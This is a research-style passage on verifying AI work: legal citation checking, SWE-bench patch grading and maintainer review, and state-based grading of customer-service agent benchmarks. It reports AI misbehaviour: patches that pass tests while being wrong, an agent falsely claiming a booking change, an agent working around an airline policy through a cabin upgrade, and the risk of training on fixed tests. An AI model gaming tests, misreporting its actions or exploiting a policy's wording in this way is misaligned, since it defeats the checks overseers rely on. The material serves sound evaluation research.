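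About 10% of the citations in the original briefs were missing from CourtListener. Suppose a checker flags every missing case as invented, and 2% of the citations in a brief are actually invented. Out of 1,000 citations, the checker would flag all 20 invented ones and about 98 genuine ones, so only 17% of its flags would be correct.

### The same answers against two records

An incomplete reference can also distort a comparison of models. Ovcharov (2026), in *Citation Grounding Measures the Oracle*, asked four models 100 questions about Ukrainian law and checked which of the statute articles they cited also appeared in a record of citations by Ukrainian courts. The check used two versions of the record, made ten weeks apart. The sparse version contained about 467,000 citations, and the dense one 331 million. The models' answers were identical in both tests:

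| Model | Apparently invented, sparse record | Apparently invented, dense record |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 14.5% | 0.3% |
| Mistral Pixtral Large | 17.7% | 0.2% |
| Amazon Nova Pro | 17.8% | 0.1% |
| Amazon Nova Lite | 20.9% | 1.1% |

The sparse record also flagged 54 different citations from a fifth system, which searched court decisions before answering. Ovcharov looked these up in a separate register of legislation and found that all 54 articles were real. They included six consecutive articles of the Customs Code, which the system had correctly cited when asked about liability for customs offences.

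Articles that courts rarely cite are the most likely to be missing. If courts have cited an article k times and the record contains a random share p of all citations, the chance that the article appears in the record is

1 − (1 − p)^k.

The sparse record held about 0.15% of the citations in the dense one. At that share, an article with 1,000 citations has a 78% chance of appearing in the sparse record, and an article with 100 has a 14% chance. Ovcharov drew random samples of the same size from the dense record and reproduced the scores from the sparse record to within about two percentage points, without using any information about the models. A sample would need about 9.6 million citations to bring every model within five points of its score on the full record.

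Completing the record didn't make the test better at ranking models. With 100 questions, the differences between models were within the margin of error at every record size, because the models had invented very few articles.

The check against the dense record rejected only four different citations from the models. Two were invented, including article 393 of the Housing Code, which ends at article 193. The third was a real article that no court in the record had cited. Ovcharov couldn't classify the fourth, article 261 of the Labour Code, which may be a repealed provision. The check can also accept false citations, because the record contains extraction errors, including articles of the Constitution numbered above 161, its last article.

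### Whether the cited page supports the claim

Even with a complete database, someone still has to read the decision. In *Is this Citation on Point?*, Verma (2026) tested whether models can do this when given the cited text. Verma took real citations from court opinions and legal briefs and replaced either the whole case or only the page number. Each model then received the lawyer's paragraph and the text at the cited location, and judged whether the text supported the claim.

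The 14 model configurations caught 93–100% of the replaced cases, but only 37–61% of the wrong pages in court opinions and 52–83% of those in briefs. On court opinions, Claude Opus 4.6 wrongly flagged the fewest valid citations (4.1%) but also caught the fewest wrong pages (36.5%).

The models often accepted a page because it came from the right dispute. In one example, a court had cited a decision for the principle that "statements must be analyzed in context". Verma replaced the correct page with one about competition between casinos in Atlantic City. GPT-5 accepted the new page and attributed words to it that were not there. When GPT-5 accepted a wrong page and the lawyer had quoted from the case, the quotation was absent from the page 92% of the time, so an ordinary text search could have caught most of those errors.

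Verma then told the models to look for the quoted words and not to accept a page merely because it was on the right topic. With these instructions, the models caught more wrong pages but also rejected more valid citations. On court opinions, GPT-5's detection rate rose from 55.5% to 68.8% and its false-alarm rate from 11.6% to 16.9%, so the gap between the two rates widened by eight percentage points. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the gap narrowed by six points because its false-alarm rate tripled.

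The labels in this test are uncertain. Three legal analysts agreed with the expected labels 88% of the time for court opinions and 84% for briefs. Some of the substituted pages may support the claim, in which case a model that accepted them was right and Verma's detection rates are too low.

Models do much better when they can read the whole decision. In *When Citations Mislead?*, Demir and Canbaz (2026) gave seven models full decisions of New York's highest court and asked them to judge claims about those decisions. A model had written most of the claims. The best models correctly classified up to 97% of the claims as supported, contradicted or not addressed. Claims that the decision did not address were harder to recognize than claims it contradicted. But a model can find support for a claim somewhere in the decision without checking that the lawyer cited the right page.

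Choosing an authority is riskier than checking one, because the right case may not be among the candidates. Demir gave models a passage that cited a case and asked which of five statements described what the case had decided, with "none of these" as a sixth option. "None" was correct for 1,670 of the 5,314 questions. Six ordinary language models wrongly chose a statement in 38–86% of those questions. Jev, a model that returns a probability for each option instead of writing text, did so in 30%. But Jev also answered "none" to 26% of the questions that had a correct statement, compared with less than 8% for the ordinary models.

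Accepting the best language model's answer only when one of the probability models agreed with it halved the number of wrong citations. People would have to review the other answers.

A model's memory cannot replace the database. *LegalCiteBench* (Chen, Yin and Zhou, 2026) asked 21 models to name from memory the cases that courts had cited in real decisions. None scored above 7 out of 100.

### Good law and sound arguments

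CourtListener doesn't record whether a precedent is still good law. Commercial citators such as Shepard's do, but a lawyer still has to read the later decisions, since a court may reject one part of a ruling and leave the rest in force. Models can add errors by accepting a false premise. When Dahl and colleagues asked the 2023 models what year certain Supreme Court decisions were overruled, the models often gave a year, although no court had overruled those decisions.

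A valid decision can also have no authority in the case at hand. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) argues that an authority supports a claim only in relation to a particular jurisdiction, date, court and stage of proceedings. For example, a Texas state court's reading of Texas law does not bind a court in Ohio applying Ohio law. A checker with only the citation and the decision could miss this.

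Nobody can look up whether a legal argument as a whole is sound. A tester can look for inconsistencies, as with bail decisions, but the opposing lawyers will disagree about whether it is sound, and an appeal court may reverse the judge who decides between them.

### Commercial research tools

Legal publishers sell AI tools that search their databases before answering. In a 2025 study that Demir cites, Magesh and colleagues found that such tools hallucinated on 17% to 33% of queries. The researchers counted wrong answers and real sources that did not support the answer, so these figures are not the share of invented cases. A public defender quoted in *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025) said that an AI assistant from one of the publishers, asked about temporary insanity in Missouri, might give a plausible answer and cite a real case that did not support it.

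The newer *Benchmarking Legal RAG* (Afane, Hariri and colleagues, 2026) covers a different task, answering 1,647 yes-or-no questions about unemployment insurance law in the 50 US states. Westlaw's AI tool answered 58% correctly and Lexis's 64%, while answering "yes" every time would have scored 50%. The researchers' own tool, STARA, scored 83%.

Government lawyers had spent more than six months compiling the reference for this test, but it was incomplete. It listed ten states with programmes or laws that let unemployed people keep their benefits while starting a business. STARA found nine of those and five more that the lawyers had missed. After correcting such omissions, Afane and colleagues raised STARA's score to 92%. They did not rescore the commercial tools, so some of their "errors" may also have been correct. The two studies asked different kinds of question, so they don't show whether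 the commercial tools have improved.

### Who pays for the checking

The person who files a document has the first duty to check its citations. US professional rules already require lawyers to verify that their authorities support their claims. Demir reports that California's state bar has proposed an explicit duty to verify that citations exist and are accurate, and that Texas has proposed requiring anyone who signs a filing to confirm that its citations, quotations and holdings are not fabricated.

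When filers don't check their citations, their opponents, court clerks and judges have to. Suppose a model drafts a brief with 20 citations in a few minutes, and a person needs ten minutes to find and read each cited page. One full check takes more than three hours. If the filer, the opponent and a clerk each do one, together they spend ten hours, most of it repeating the same work. If the filer attached every cited page, the others would still have to read the pages but wouldn't have to find them.

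An opponent who doesn't check the citations may also lose money. In Noland v. Land of the Free (2025), a California appeals court sanctioned a lawyer for invented citations but refused to make the lawyer pay the other side. They had not alerted the court to the false citations and had apparently noticed them only after the court raised the issue. Verma suggests that courts may come to expect lawyers to check the other side's citations too, though the law on this is still developing.

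Automatic checking moves some of the cost back to the filer. *GANDR* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which one agent drafts a legal answer and another compares each claim with its cited source. Two people with legal training reviewed 148 claims and judged that the second agent caught 88% of the poorly supported ones and that 80% of its flags were right. The whole system cost 3.0 to 3.3 times as much to run as a single model that drafted and reviewed its own answer, so the audit cost roughly twice as much as the draft. The system checked claims only against passages it already had, so these figures exclude the cost of obtaining court decisions.

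That cost is highest for people without a subscription. PACER, the US federal courts' record system, charges by the page, and Liu and colleagues report that commercial providers charge up to $100 per query. People who represent themselves in court are the most likely to rely on a chatbot for drafting and the least likely to have access to a commercial database. Canada has a free national database, CanLII, which is nearly complete for cases decided after 2001, so an Ontario tribunal could say that checking whether a case exists takes only "a simple search on CanLII".

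## Software patches checked by tests, reference fixes and maintainers

Unlike a legal argument, a program can be run to see whether it works. When an AI agent writes a patch (a set of changes to existing code), automatic tests can check it before a person reads it. SWE-bench, a benchmark released in 2023, uses such tests to score agents on 2,294 real problems from 12 open-source Python projects. Researchers have since compared its results with those of stronger tests and with the judgments of expert auditors and project maintainers.

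### How SWE-bench grades a patch

Each task starts from an issue, which is a bug report or feature request. A developer originally answered the issue with a pull request, a proposed code change, and the project's maintainers merged it. *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act* (2026) describes how the benchmark's builders chose their cases. They kept only merged pull requests that resolved an issue and changed at least one test file. At least one test also had to fail before the change and pass after it.

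The agent receives the issue and the code from before the fix, but not the tests. Some of the tests fail on the old code and should pass once a patch resolves the issue. Others already pass and must continue to pass, to check that the patch hasn't broken something else. Suppose a function crashes on an empty list. One test would call it with an empty list, and another might call it with three numbers. The patch counts as correct only if every test passes.

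The developer's tests mostly compare outputs for a few chosen inputs with fixed answers, unlike property-based tests. They are a partial oracle because the developer wrote them to check one particular fix. They may pass a patch with mistakes that the original fix didn't contain, or fail a correct patch that differs from it in some details.

In 2024, OpenAI tried to remove the worst cases by having three engineers review each of 1,699 tasks for unclear issues and unfair tests. It kept 500 tasks as SWE-bench Verified.

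### Wrong patches that pass

A user of SymPy, a library for symbolic mathematics, reported that creating the point (1, 2) with automatic evaluation switched off caused an error about imaginary coordinates. An agent's patch skipped the check for imaginary coordinates whenever evaluation was off. The error disappeared and the tests passed, but the library now accepted points with imaginary coordinates. The human developer had repaired the check instead.

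In *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025) looked for such cases among 877 passing patches that three agent systems had written for SWE-bench Verified. SWE-bench runs only the test files that the human developer changed, so they first ran all of each project's tests. This step alone showed that 7.8% of the patches were wrong.

Wang and colleagues then built PatchDiff, which applies differential testing, the method used on C compilers, to the agent's patch and the human fix. A language model reads both patches and the surrounding code, then writes tests meant to pass with one patch and fail with the other. PatchDiff runs each test 20 times with each patch to discard tests whose results vary at random. It found a separating test for 29.6% of the passing patches, and Wang and colleagues called these patches suspicious.

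They inspected 77 of the suspicious patches by hand. Only 22 (28.6%) were certainly wrong and four were certainly right. They couldn't tell whether the other 51 were right or wrong.

A patch can differ from the human fix without being wrong. The human fix may include changes unrelated to the issue, or the test that distinguishes the two patches may use an input for which the program has no defined behaviour. Most often, the issue doesn't specify which behaviour is correct. For example, one issue in the plotting library Matplotlib described an error when saving a figure in Python's own storage format. The agent's patch dropped the figure's canvas, the object that draws it, so the canvas was empty after reloading, whereas the human fix kept it available. The only request in the issue was for saving to work, so either behaviour might be acceptable.

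Wang and colleagues combined both checks and estimated that 11% of passing patches were wrong, which inflated the agents' scores by about six percentage points. This estimate counts all the undecided patches as right. If they were all wrong, the share of wrong patches would be about 31%.

Those agents predate the current models, but a later project, SWE-ABS, also found many false passes. According to *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (2026), the project strengthened the tests for SWE-bench Verified by generating plausible wrong patches and adding tests that reject them. The new tests rejected about 20% of the top 30 entries' patches that had passed the old tests, and all 30 entries changed rank. Some of the rejected patches may be correct, since a stronger test can be too strict.

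Comparing a patch with a human fix also works only if the fix is right. For its benchmark *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), Cognition, which sells a coding agent, audited the fixes that projects had merged and often found subtle cases that they handled badly. The benchmark's reference solution differs from the merged fix in 80% of the tasks, although some of these differences may not be corrections. One merged fix contained a security hole.

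### Right patches that fail

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) reported an audit of 138 tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious flaws in the tests or description of 59.4% of the tasks. The tests required specific implementation details in 35.5% of the tasks and checked for functions missing from the description in 18.8%.

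One of these tasks came from Pylint, a tool that analyses Python code. The issue was a request for its diagrams to show the types that programmers had declared. The human fix added a function called get_annotation, which the tests import by name. The name isn't in the issue, so a patch that draws the diagrams correctly but uses a different function name fails before any test runs.

The 59.4% applies only to tasks that were hard for o3, but that is 82 tasks, or 16% of the whole benchmark. If no agent could pass those 82 without guessing, the highest possible score would be about 84%. The best published score at the time was 80.9%.

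Some models could do better than guess, because their training data included the answers. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, from the web framework Django, the tests required a parameter called edit_only that the description didn't specify. The model's reasoning showed that it had learned the parameter from a later Django release. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro.

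It later withdrew that recommendation too. In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automatic filter flagged 286 of SWE-Bench Pro's 731 public tasks as possibly flawed. AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 of these broken (27.4% of all 731), and human engineers judged 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken. Neither review examined the 445 tasks that the filter had not flagged.

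The two groups of reviewers disagreed most about weak tests. The engineers named them as the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark, and the agents in 4.1%. Weak tests are easy to overlook because people usually investigate only the patches that fail. OpenAI's first audit had examined only tasks that a model often failed, so it was poorly suited to finding tests that were too easy to pass.

Dan, Da and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, describe a repair of the same benchmark. They call a task valid if every solution that satisfies the instructions passes and every other solution fails. By that standard they repaired 391 of the 731 tasks and discarded 89:

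| Main defect | Usual effect | Repaired | Discarded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault in the grading program or test environment | Right patches fail | 228 | 19 |
| Tests require something the instructions don't state | Right patches fail | 119 | 22 |
| Instructions contradict the tests | Right patches fail | 10 | 5 |
| Tests miss part of the change | Wrong patches pass | 1 | 33 |
| Instructions give away the solution | Task too easy | 18 | 4 |
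| Other | Varies | 15 | 6 |

Most repairs to the instructions were short. In one task, the tests required the name "Sample", but the instructions led agents to report "Sample.app", so the engineers added a sentence saying that the program should remove the ".app" ending. A second engineer, who had seen neither the original task nor the reference solution, then had to solve the task from the corrected text alone. The engineers didn't write new tests, so they discarded nearly all the tasks whose tests were too weak. In one, the tests covered only the error cases of a new storage feature, so a version that never stored anything would have passed.

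The review took 23 engineers 404 hours, or about two hours for each of the 200 tasks that the final audits had flagged. Claude Opus 5 passed 99.4% of the 642 remaining tasks, so the tests wrongly rejected at most 0.6% of its patches, but the score doesn't show how many wrong patches they accepted.

### Four maintainers and 296 patches

A maintainer can judge things that tests don't cover, such as whether the code will be easy to change later. METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI systems, recruited four maintainers from three of the SWE-bench projects: the machine-learning library scikit-learn, the documentation tool Sphinx and the testing tool pytest. The maintainers reviewed 296 patches written by agents based on five models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and said whether they would merge each one. They also reviewed 47 of the original human fixes, without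 knowing which patches came from people.

The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human fixes, although their projects had merged all of them. METR took this as a measure of how much such decisions vary and divided every acceptance rate by 0.68. If 60% of an agent's patches pass the tests and maintainers would merge 25%, the adjusted merge rate is 0.25 / 0.68, or 37%, which is 23 points below the test pass rate. In METR's results, the average gap was 35 points before this adjustment and 24 points after it. Even with the adjustment, maintainers would have rejected about half of the patches that passed the tests.

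The adjustment is uncertain because it rests on only 47 patches. The true acceptance rate for human fixes could plausibly be from 54% to 80%, and METR's error margins don't include this uncertainty. Maintainers may also have recognized some fixes that their own projects had merged, which would raise the human rate and make the agents look worse by comparison.

Maintainers rejected patches for three main reasons: the patch didn't properly resolve the issue, it broke other code, or the code was poor, for instance because it was long-winded or ignored the project's conventions. The tests should have caught the first two. SWE-bench doesn't measure the third, so a higher score can hide a lack of progress. Claude Opus 4 passed the tests on many more tasks than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but maintainers would have merged hardly any more of its patches, because most of the additional passing patches had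 poor code.

METR also estimated the task length, measured in human working time, at which a model succeeds half the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, this was about 50 minutes based on the tests and 8 minutes based on the maintainers' judgments.

METR warns against reading the result as a limit on what agents can do. The agents had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human developers usually revise their work after a review. Better instructions might fix many of the code-quality problems. The review was also artificial, since the issues were old and the maintainers couldn't run the projects' usual automatic checks. But METR told the maintainers to ignore missing tests, which favoured the agents.

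The maintainers also reviewed patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 issues, and found a valid patch for only one issue. This seems to conflict with OpenAI's audit, but METR's sample was small and not random, and the two studies used different standards. OpenAI's engineers considered whether a working solution could fail the tests, while a maintainer may reject a working solution for its style.

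### Merge standards for newer models

Nobody appears to have repeated METR's review with this year's models. The closest substitutes are benchmarks in which maintainers write down their standards in advance. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes how more than 20 open-source developers spent over 40 hours on each task, listing the criteria they would apply in a review. A patch that fails any essential criterion scores zero. Some criteria are ordinary tests, some limit which files a patch may change, and a language model judges others, such as readability.

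In one task, Claude Opus 4.8 had to send all of a program's warnings through a single new function. For warnings several lines long, it sent the first line through the function and printed the rest directly. The output is identical, but the patch fails because a later change to the function would affect only the first line. A tester who wanted only working code would call this failure a false alarm.

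Cognition reports scores of 45.5% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 42.8% for GPT-6 Astra on the harder second version of this benchmark. These scores don't show whether the gap METR found has narrowed, because the tasks are larger than those in SWE-bench and the score is a weighted total rather than the share of patches a maintainer would merge.

*SWE-Gate* (Li, 2026) tests function and review standards separately, which isolates the gap between them more directly. Of 644 repairs that passed the functional tests, 221 (34%) broke requirements based on reviewers' comments on real pull requests.

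Written criteria can have the same faults as tests, so their authors try them on patches of known quality. For FrontierCode, each task's author writes a lazy or deliberately wrong solution that should fail and an unusual but valid one that should pass. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Pigott, 2026) supplies similar control patches for nearly half of 100 tasks. FrontierCode can also have a language model adapt the tests to the names an agent has chosen, which would have solved the problem with get_annotation. The verdict then depends partly on whether the model adapts the tests correctly.

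Forty hours is a lot of expert time for one task, but the criteria are reusable. If they are used on 100 patches, that comes to 24 minutes per patch. In everyday development nearly every issue is new, so a maintainer has to read each patch and can't spread the work over many patches.

Maintainers also make mistakes. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined 30 merged patches written by agents that claimed to have made a program faster. Measurements confirmed the improvement in 18 of them, but nine brought no significant gain or made things worse. For 17 of the 28 patches that came with tests, the tests also passed on the old code, so passing them was no evidence of an improvement. FrontierCode checks for this by running the agent's tests on the old code and requiring them to fail.

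### Choosing the patches that pass

Developers also use tests to choose among an agent's patches. Suppose 30% of the patches are correct, and the tests pass every correct patch and a quarter of the incorrect ones. Of 1,000 patches, 300 correct and 175 incorrect ones pass, so 63% of the passing patches (300 / 475) are correct. Selecting by tests more than doubles the share of correct patches, but over a third of the selected patches are still incorrect.

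An agent that fails can try again until a patch passes. If all tasks are equally hard, this doesn't change the 63%, because each new patch that passes has the same chance of being right. But tasks differ in difficulty, and the agent makes most of its repeated attempts on the hard ones. Say that half the tasks are easy, with 55% of patches right, and half are hard, with 5% right. The average is still 30%, and the tests still pass a quarter of wrong patches. The agent submits the first patch that passes:

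| Attempts allowed | Tasks with a passing patch | Right | Wrong | Share of passing patches that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48% | 30% | 18% | 63% |
| 2 | 69% | 41% | 28% | 60% |
| 5 | 91% | 48% | 42% | 53% |
| No limit | 100% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

The test score rises from 48% to 100%, while the share of passing patches that are correct falls from 63% to 50%. If a wrong patch does as much harm as a correct one does good, the agent should stop after two attempts. If a wrong patch does twice as much harm, even one attempt does more harm than good.

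Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, found this pattern in experiments. They had models write up to 200 solutions to each HumanEval problem, selected solutions using the benchmark's ordinary tests, and then checked them with a much larger set. When wrong solutions were penalized, the best number of attempts was often below ten, even if computation was free. Weaker models also produced more wrong solutions that passed the ordinary tests. If only 63% of a weak model's passing solutions are correct, no amount of resampling will let it match a stronger model that is correct 70% of the time on its first attempt. The models in the study are old, but this limit is arithmetic and applies to newer models too.

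Tests that are too strict do less damage here, because an agent whose correct patch fails can write another. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024), an earlier study of repeated attempts, still warns about both kinds of error. If the tests require an unstated name, as in the Pylint task, more attempts mainly give the agent more chances to guess it.

Training on the same tests can further lower the share of passing patches that are right. In the first case above, 37% of the examples would be wrong if developers trained a model on its own passing patches. Random errors would mostly slow learning, but a fixed set of tests keeps missing the same kinds of errors, and a model can learn to produce them. Suppose training raises the share of right patches from 30% to 40%, but also raises the share of wrong patches that pass from a quarter to three quarters. The pass rate then rises from 48% to 85%, while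 the share of passing patches that are right falls from 63% to 47%.

Stroebl and colleagues point out that they would have missed their results if they had used the same tests to select solutions and to score them. The final score needs to come from tests not used in training or selection, or from human review of a sample of patches.

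## Agents checked by the state they leave behind

Many agents act directly on records such as bookings and bank accounts, so a tester can check their work by looking at the records afterwards. τ-bench, a benchmark from the software company Sierra, does this for customer-service agents. A language model plays the customer, and the agent uses tools to read and change a database under a written policy.

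In one airline task, a distressed customer with a basic economy ticket wants to postpone the flight by two days. The policy forbids changing flights on such tickets, so the correct response under the benchmark is to refuse.

### Comparing the final database

Each task comes with the actions that a correct agent would take, and these determine the expected final database. After the conversation, a program compares the expected database with the actual one. In some tasks the agent's reply must also contain a particular piece of text, such as a price. *Veritas* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) explains the main advantage of checking the database: an agent can write that it has cancelled a booking when it hasn't, and only the database shows whether it did.

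When the right response is to refuse, the expected database is the same as the starting one. These are the verdicts on five ways of handling the booking:

| What the agent does | Final database | Verdict | Acceptable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explains the rule and refuses | Unchanged | Pass | Yes |
| Does nothing | Unchanged | Pass | No |
| Falsely tells the customer that the flights have changed | Unchanged | Pass | No |
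| Changes the flights, then restores every field | Unchanged | Pass | No, it broke the policy |
| Upgrades the cabin, then changes the flights | Changed | Fail | Arguably |

Claude Opus 4.5 chose the last option. The policy let customers with any ticket change cabin and barred flight changes only on basic economy tickets. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5* calls this a legitimate solution, but adds that clever ways around a constraint could count as gaming the rules in other contexts. The policy's wording allows each step, but the airline may not have meant to allow the combination, and comparing databases cannot show what it meant.

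*τ²-Bench* (2025), the first successor, added three kinds of check: tests of conditions in the final state, searches of the record for required actions, and a model's judgments of statements about the conversation. The agent that does nothing would fail a check that requires looking up the booking, and a model reading the conversation might detect the false statement. But each task uses only some of the checks. In Sierra's *𝜏³-Bench*, a later version, success on the new banking tasks again depends on whether the agent made the right database updates.

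### Credit for doing nothing

Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) audited ten agent benchmarks in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*. They compiled a checklist from known faults, software-testing practice and their own experience, scored each benchmark on every item, and ran experiments to confirm suspected flaws. Seven benchmarks had flawed methods for judging outcomes, seven had flaws in their tasks or set-up, and all ten had gaps in their reporting of results.

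An agent that returned nothing passed 38% of τ-bench's airline tasks and 6% of its retail tasks. An agent based on GPT-4o passed 35% of the airline tasks. Another trivial agent, which recited the whole database, passed 40% of the airline tasks and 9.6% of the retail tasks, because its replies also contained the text the grader checked for.

Ordinary scores are hard to interpret when an idle agent would pass some of the tasks. Suppose an agent passes 56% of the airline tasks, including the 38% that an idle agent would pass. It has passed only 29% of the remaining tasks (18 of every 62). Zhu and colleagues recommend publishing the scores of trivial agents alongside those of real ones.

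Their checklist sets three conditions for comparing states. The expected states must include every acceptable outcome. The comparison must cover records that should stay the same as well as those that should change. And the expected change must be complex enough that an agent can't produce it by accident or by doing nothing.

Zhu and colleagues also corrected CVE-Bench, which tests whether agents can exploit weaknesses in websites. In one type of attack, the agent makes a database pause and infers its contents from the delay. The grader looked for the pause command in the database's log, but the command could appear there without running. This flaw had inflated success rates by 32.5 percentage points. In another attack, the agent had to make the website contact a forbidden server, but the agent could contact the server itself. Preventing this lowered success rates by another 10%.

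The checklist credited τ-bench with correct answer keys because the benchmark's paper described checking them by hand, but later audits found many errors. In *SABER*, Cuadron, Yu and colleagues (2025) describe a key in which a product is exchanged for the identical product, although the policy required a different option. In another key, a customer receives a $150 certificate without the flight change or cancellation that the policy required first. Princeton HAL's *Benchmark* page lists known problems in 24 of the 50 original airline tasks. Sierra has since corrected tasks in all three older domains (airline, retail and telecoms), partly in response to outside audits.

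### Audits in 2026

In *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, Vaghasiya, Bhat and colleagues (2026) had three experts review the full records of 112 τ²-bench runs. The experts disagreed with 11 of the official verdicts. Eight were false failures and three were false passes, so the official score was about 4.5 points too low.

In one false failure, a customer cancelled two reservations and asked what the other upcoming flights cost. The agent added $402 and $306 and correctly answered $708. The grader checked for "1628", a total that included the cancelled reservations. In one false pass, a customer wanted to return two orders, but the agent handed the conversation to a human without using the return tool. This left the database unchanged, which matched the grader's target state, so the agent passed.

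Graders can also be too strict. *Benchmarks as Software* (2026) reports an audit of Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark in which agents work through a computer's command line. The audit found that 28 tasks, about a third of the total, needed repair. In 57% of these, the grader and the instructions didn't match. One grader required a database file to stay identical byte for byte, but the instructions didn't mention this.

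### Properties of the booking

A tester without an expected database can still check properties of the booking. The payments must add up to the new fare, the passengers must stay the same, and no other customer's record may change. A program can check all this with very little computation.

*Agent-Diff* (2026) uses this approach on 224 tasks in scheduling, messaging, file management and project management. It computes every difference between the state before and after each run, so it can detect changes to unrelated records. AppWorld, a benchmark with nine simulated apps, also tests for unintended changes, according to *When Interfaces Speak* (2026). By contrast, Zhu and colleagues found that OSWorld, a popular benchmark of computer use, checked only the parts of the state relevant to each task, so an agent could damage other parts and still pass.

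*DocOps* (2026) tested such checks by planting errors in finished office documents. Its coded checks caught 174 of 180, including 34 of 36 changes to content that should have stayed the same. But these checks were written for particular tasks. Checks of general properties catch gross errors but miss plausible ones, such as moving the right customer to the wrong flight at the correct fare. An agent that does nothing also satisfies all the booking properties listed above.

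### Changing the customer or the order

Metamorphic relations for the booking are easy to write. If the tester renames the customer throughout the database and the conversation, the agent should make the same changes as before. The booking also shouldn't depend on whether the customer asks about baggage or flights first.

Reordering is safe only if the requests don't affect each other. Under this airline's policy, a customer may upgrade and then change flights, but not the reverse. A tester who treated the order as irrelevant would report a violation even though the agent had followed the policy.

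The tester also needs a copy of the system that can be reset, because the second run must start from the same booking as the first. Benchmarks provide this, but a live airline system usually can't undo a sale.

Even after a reset, the same agent may act differently. Princeton HAL's *Consistency on τ-bench (airline, clean)* covers the 26 airline tasks without known problems. The most consistent agent it lists completed 83.1% of tasks. If an agent succeeds in 83% of independent attempts at a task, then in 28% of pairs of attempts, one will succeed and the other fail (2 × 0.83 × 0.17). The tester must therefore repeat both versions several times to see whether the edit made a difference.

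Zheng and colleagues include autonomous agents among the systems that researchers test with metamorphic relations. An experiment in *τ²-Bench* came close to such a test by presenting the same telecoms problems as a conversation with a customer and as a written ticket. The customer's phone had to end up working in both versions, but the success rate was 18 points lower in conversation for GPT-4.1 and 25 points lower for o4-mini. The ticket version also let the agent operate the phone directly, so the change in wording can't explain the whole gap.

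A repeat run in that study cost only about 8.6 cents for the agent and 5.9 cents for the simulated customer. In 13 of 100 airline conversations, the simulated customer made a mistake that prevented the agent from completing the task.

### Comparing several agents

In a differential test, the tester gives the booking to several agents, each with its own copy of the database. Three agents cost about three times as much as one. They may also legitimately disagree. For example, one may refuse the change while another offers the upgrade, and a person then has to decide whether both are acceptable.

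Cuadron and colleagues compared agents' runs with successful reference runs and measured the difference in the number of steps, separating steps that changed records from those that only read them. Each extra or missing change lowered the odds of success by 87–96% on airline tasks and 55–92% on retail tasks, while each extra or missing read lowered them by 1–19%. The gap between the two is partly a result of the grading, since reading a record can't alter the database that the grader compares. Still, a tester can ignore most differences in how agents look things up and compare only what they change.

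The comparison can also test the grader. Zhang and colleagues had agents write graders for 58 τ²-bench tasks without seeing the answers. They then compared the verdicts with the official ones on 166 runs, including empty runs and runs with the last database change removed. Their system scored 0.79 on Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement corrected for chance, while seven other agent systems using the same model scored from 0.16 to 0.73. Across the benchmarks in the study, the generated graders erred mainly by rejecting correct work. They are not accurate enough to replace the official grader, but each disagreement gives an auditor a specific run to examine.

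### Models that read the record

A model judge reads the record of what the agent said and did, and decides whether the agent did the job. In the booking example, the judge could detect a false statement to the customer or a forbidden change that the agent later reversed, neither of which shows in the final database.

Agreement figures for such judges can mislead. *AgentLTL* (2026) checks agents' records against coded rules, one of which tests whether the record supports the agent's answer. This rule and a model judge agreed on 77.6% of 1,917 records. But the rule accepted only 20.9% of answers and the judge 6.4%, so they would have agreed on 75.4% by chance (0.209 × 0.064 + 0.791 × 0.936). Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.09.

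Written criteria may help the judge. *Talk, Evaluate, Diagnose* (2026) gave its judge notes on what the agent had to achieve, and reports kappas of 0.84 to 0.92 between the judge and a human rater, but it counted ambiguous cases as agreement, which raises these values.

Results vary widely in computer use, where the record is mostly screenshots. *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026) compared a judge with people on 80 tasks. They agreed on 75, and the judge wrongly failed the other five. It passed none of the 60 tasks that people failed, though with a sample that small, the true false-pass rate could still be as high as 5%.

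Other judges were more lenient. *iOSWorld* (2026) compared judges with human graders on individual criteria for 128 runs of a phone agent. A judge that read the whole record wrongly passed 79 criteria and wrongly failed 69. Another judge wrongly passed 188. *Catching One in Five* (2026) compared a judge with human review of transaction agents in live use, and the judge caught only about a fifth of the defects.

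A program that can inspect the state directly judges tasks more accurately than a model looking at screenshots. In *OpenComputer* (2026), coded checks matched human verdicts on 113 of 120 tasks, while a model judge matched them on 95. A screenshot of a terminal, for instance, shows only part of its contents, so the judge has to infer the rest. The model judge agreed with people on 92.2% of individual criteria, but a single mistake can change the verdict on a whole task.

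Judges can also make scores unstable. Vaghasiya and colleagues ran the same agent 23 times on LiveMCPBench, where a model writes new grading criteria for every run and then applies them. Scores ranged from 57.9% to 76.8%. Some of this variation came from the agent, which redid the tasks in each run.

Vaghasiya and colleagues therefore built a benchmark in which coded checks come first. A model judges only what can't be checked from the state, such as whether the agent communicated clearly, and it can't overrule a failed check. The benchmark's verdicts matched experts' verdicts in 401 of 420 cases, and all 19 errors were false failures.

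### What reading the record costs

Long records are hard to process. *OSWorld-Pro* (2026) sometimes sent its judge hundreds of screenshots in one request, which could require 500 megabytes, and got this to work only with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models.

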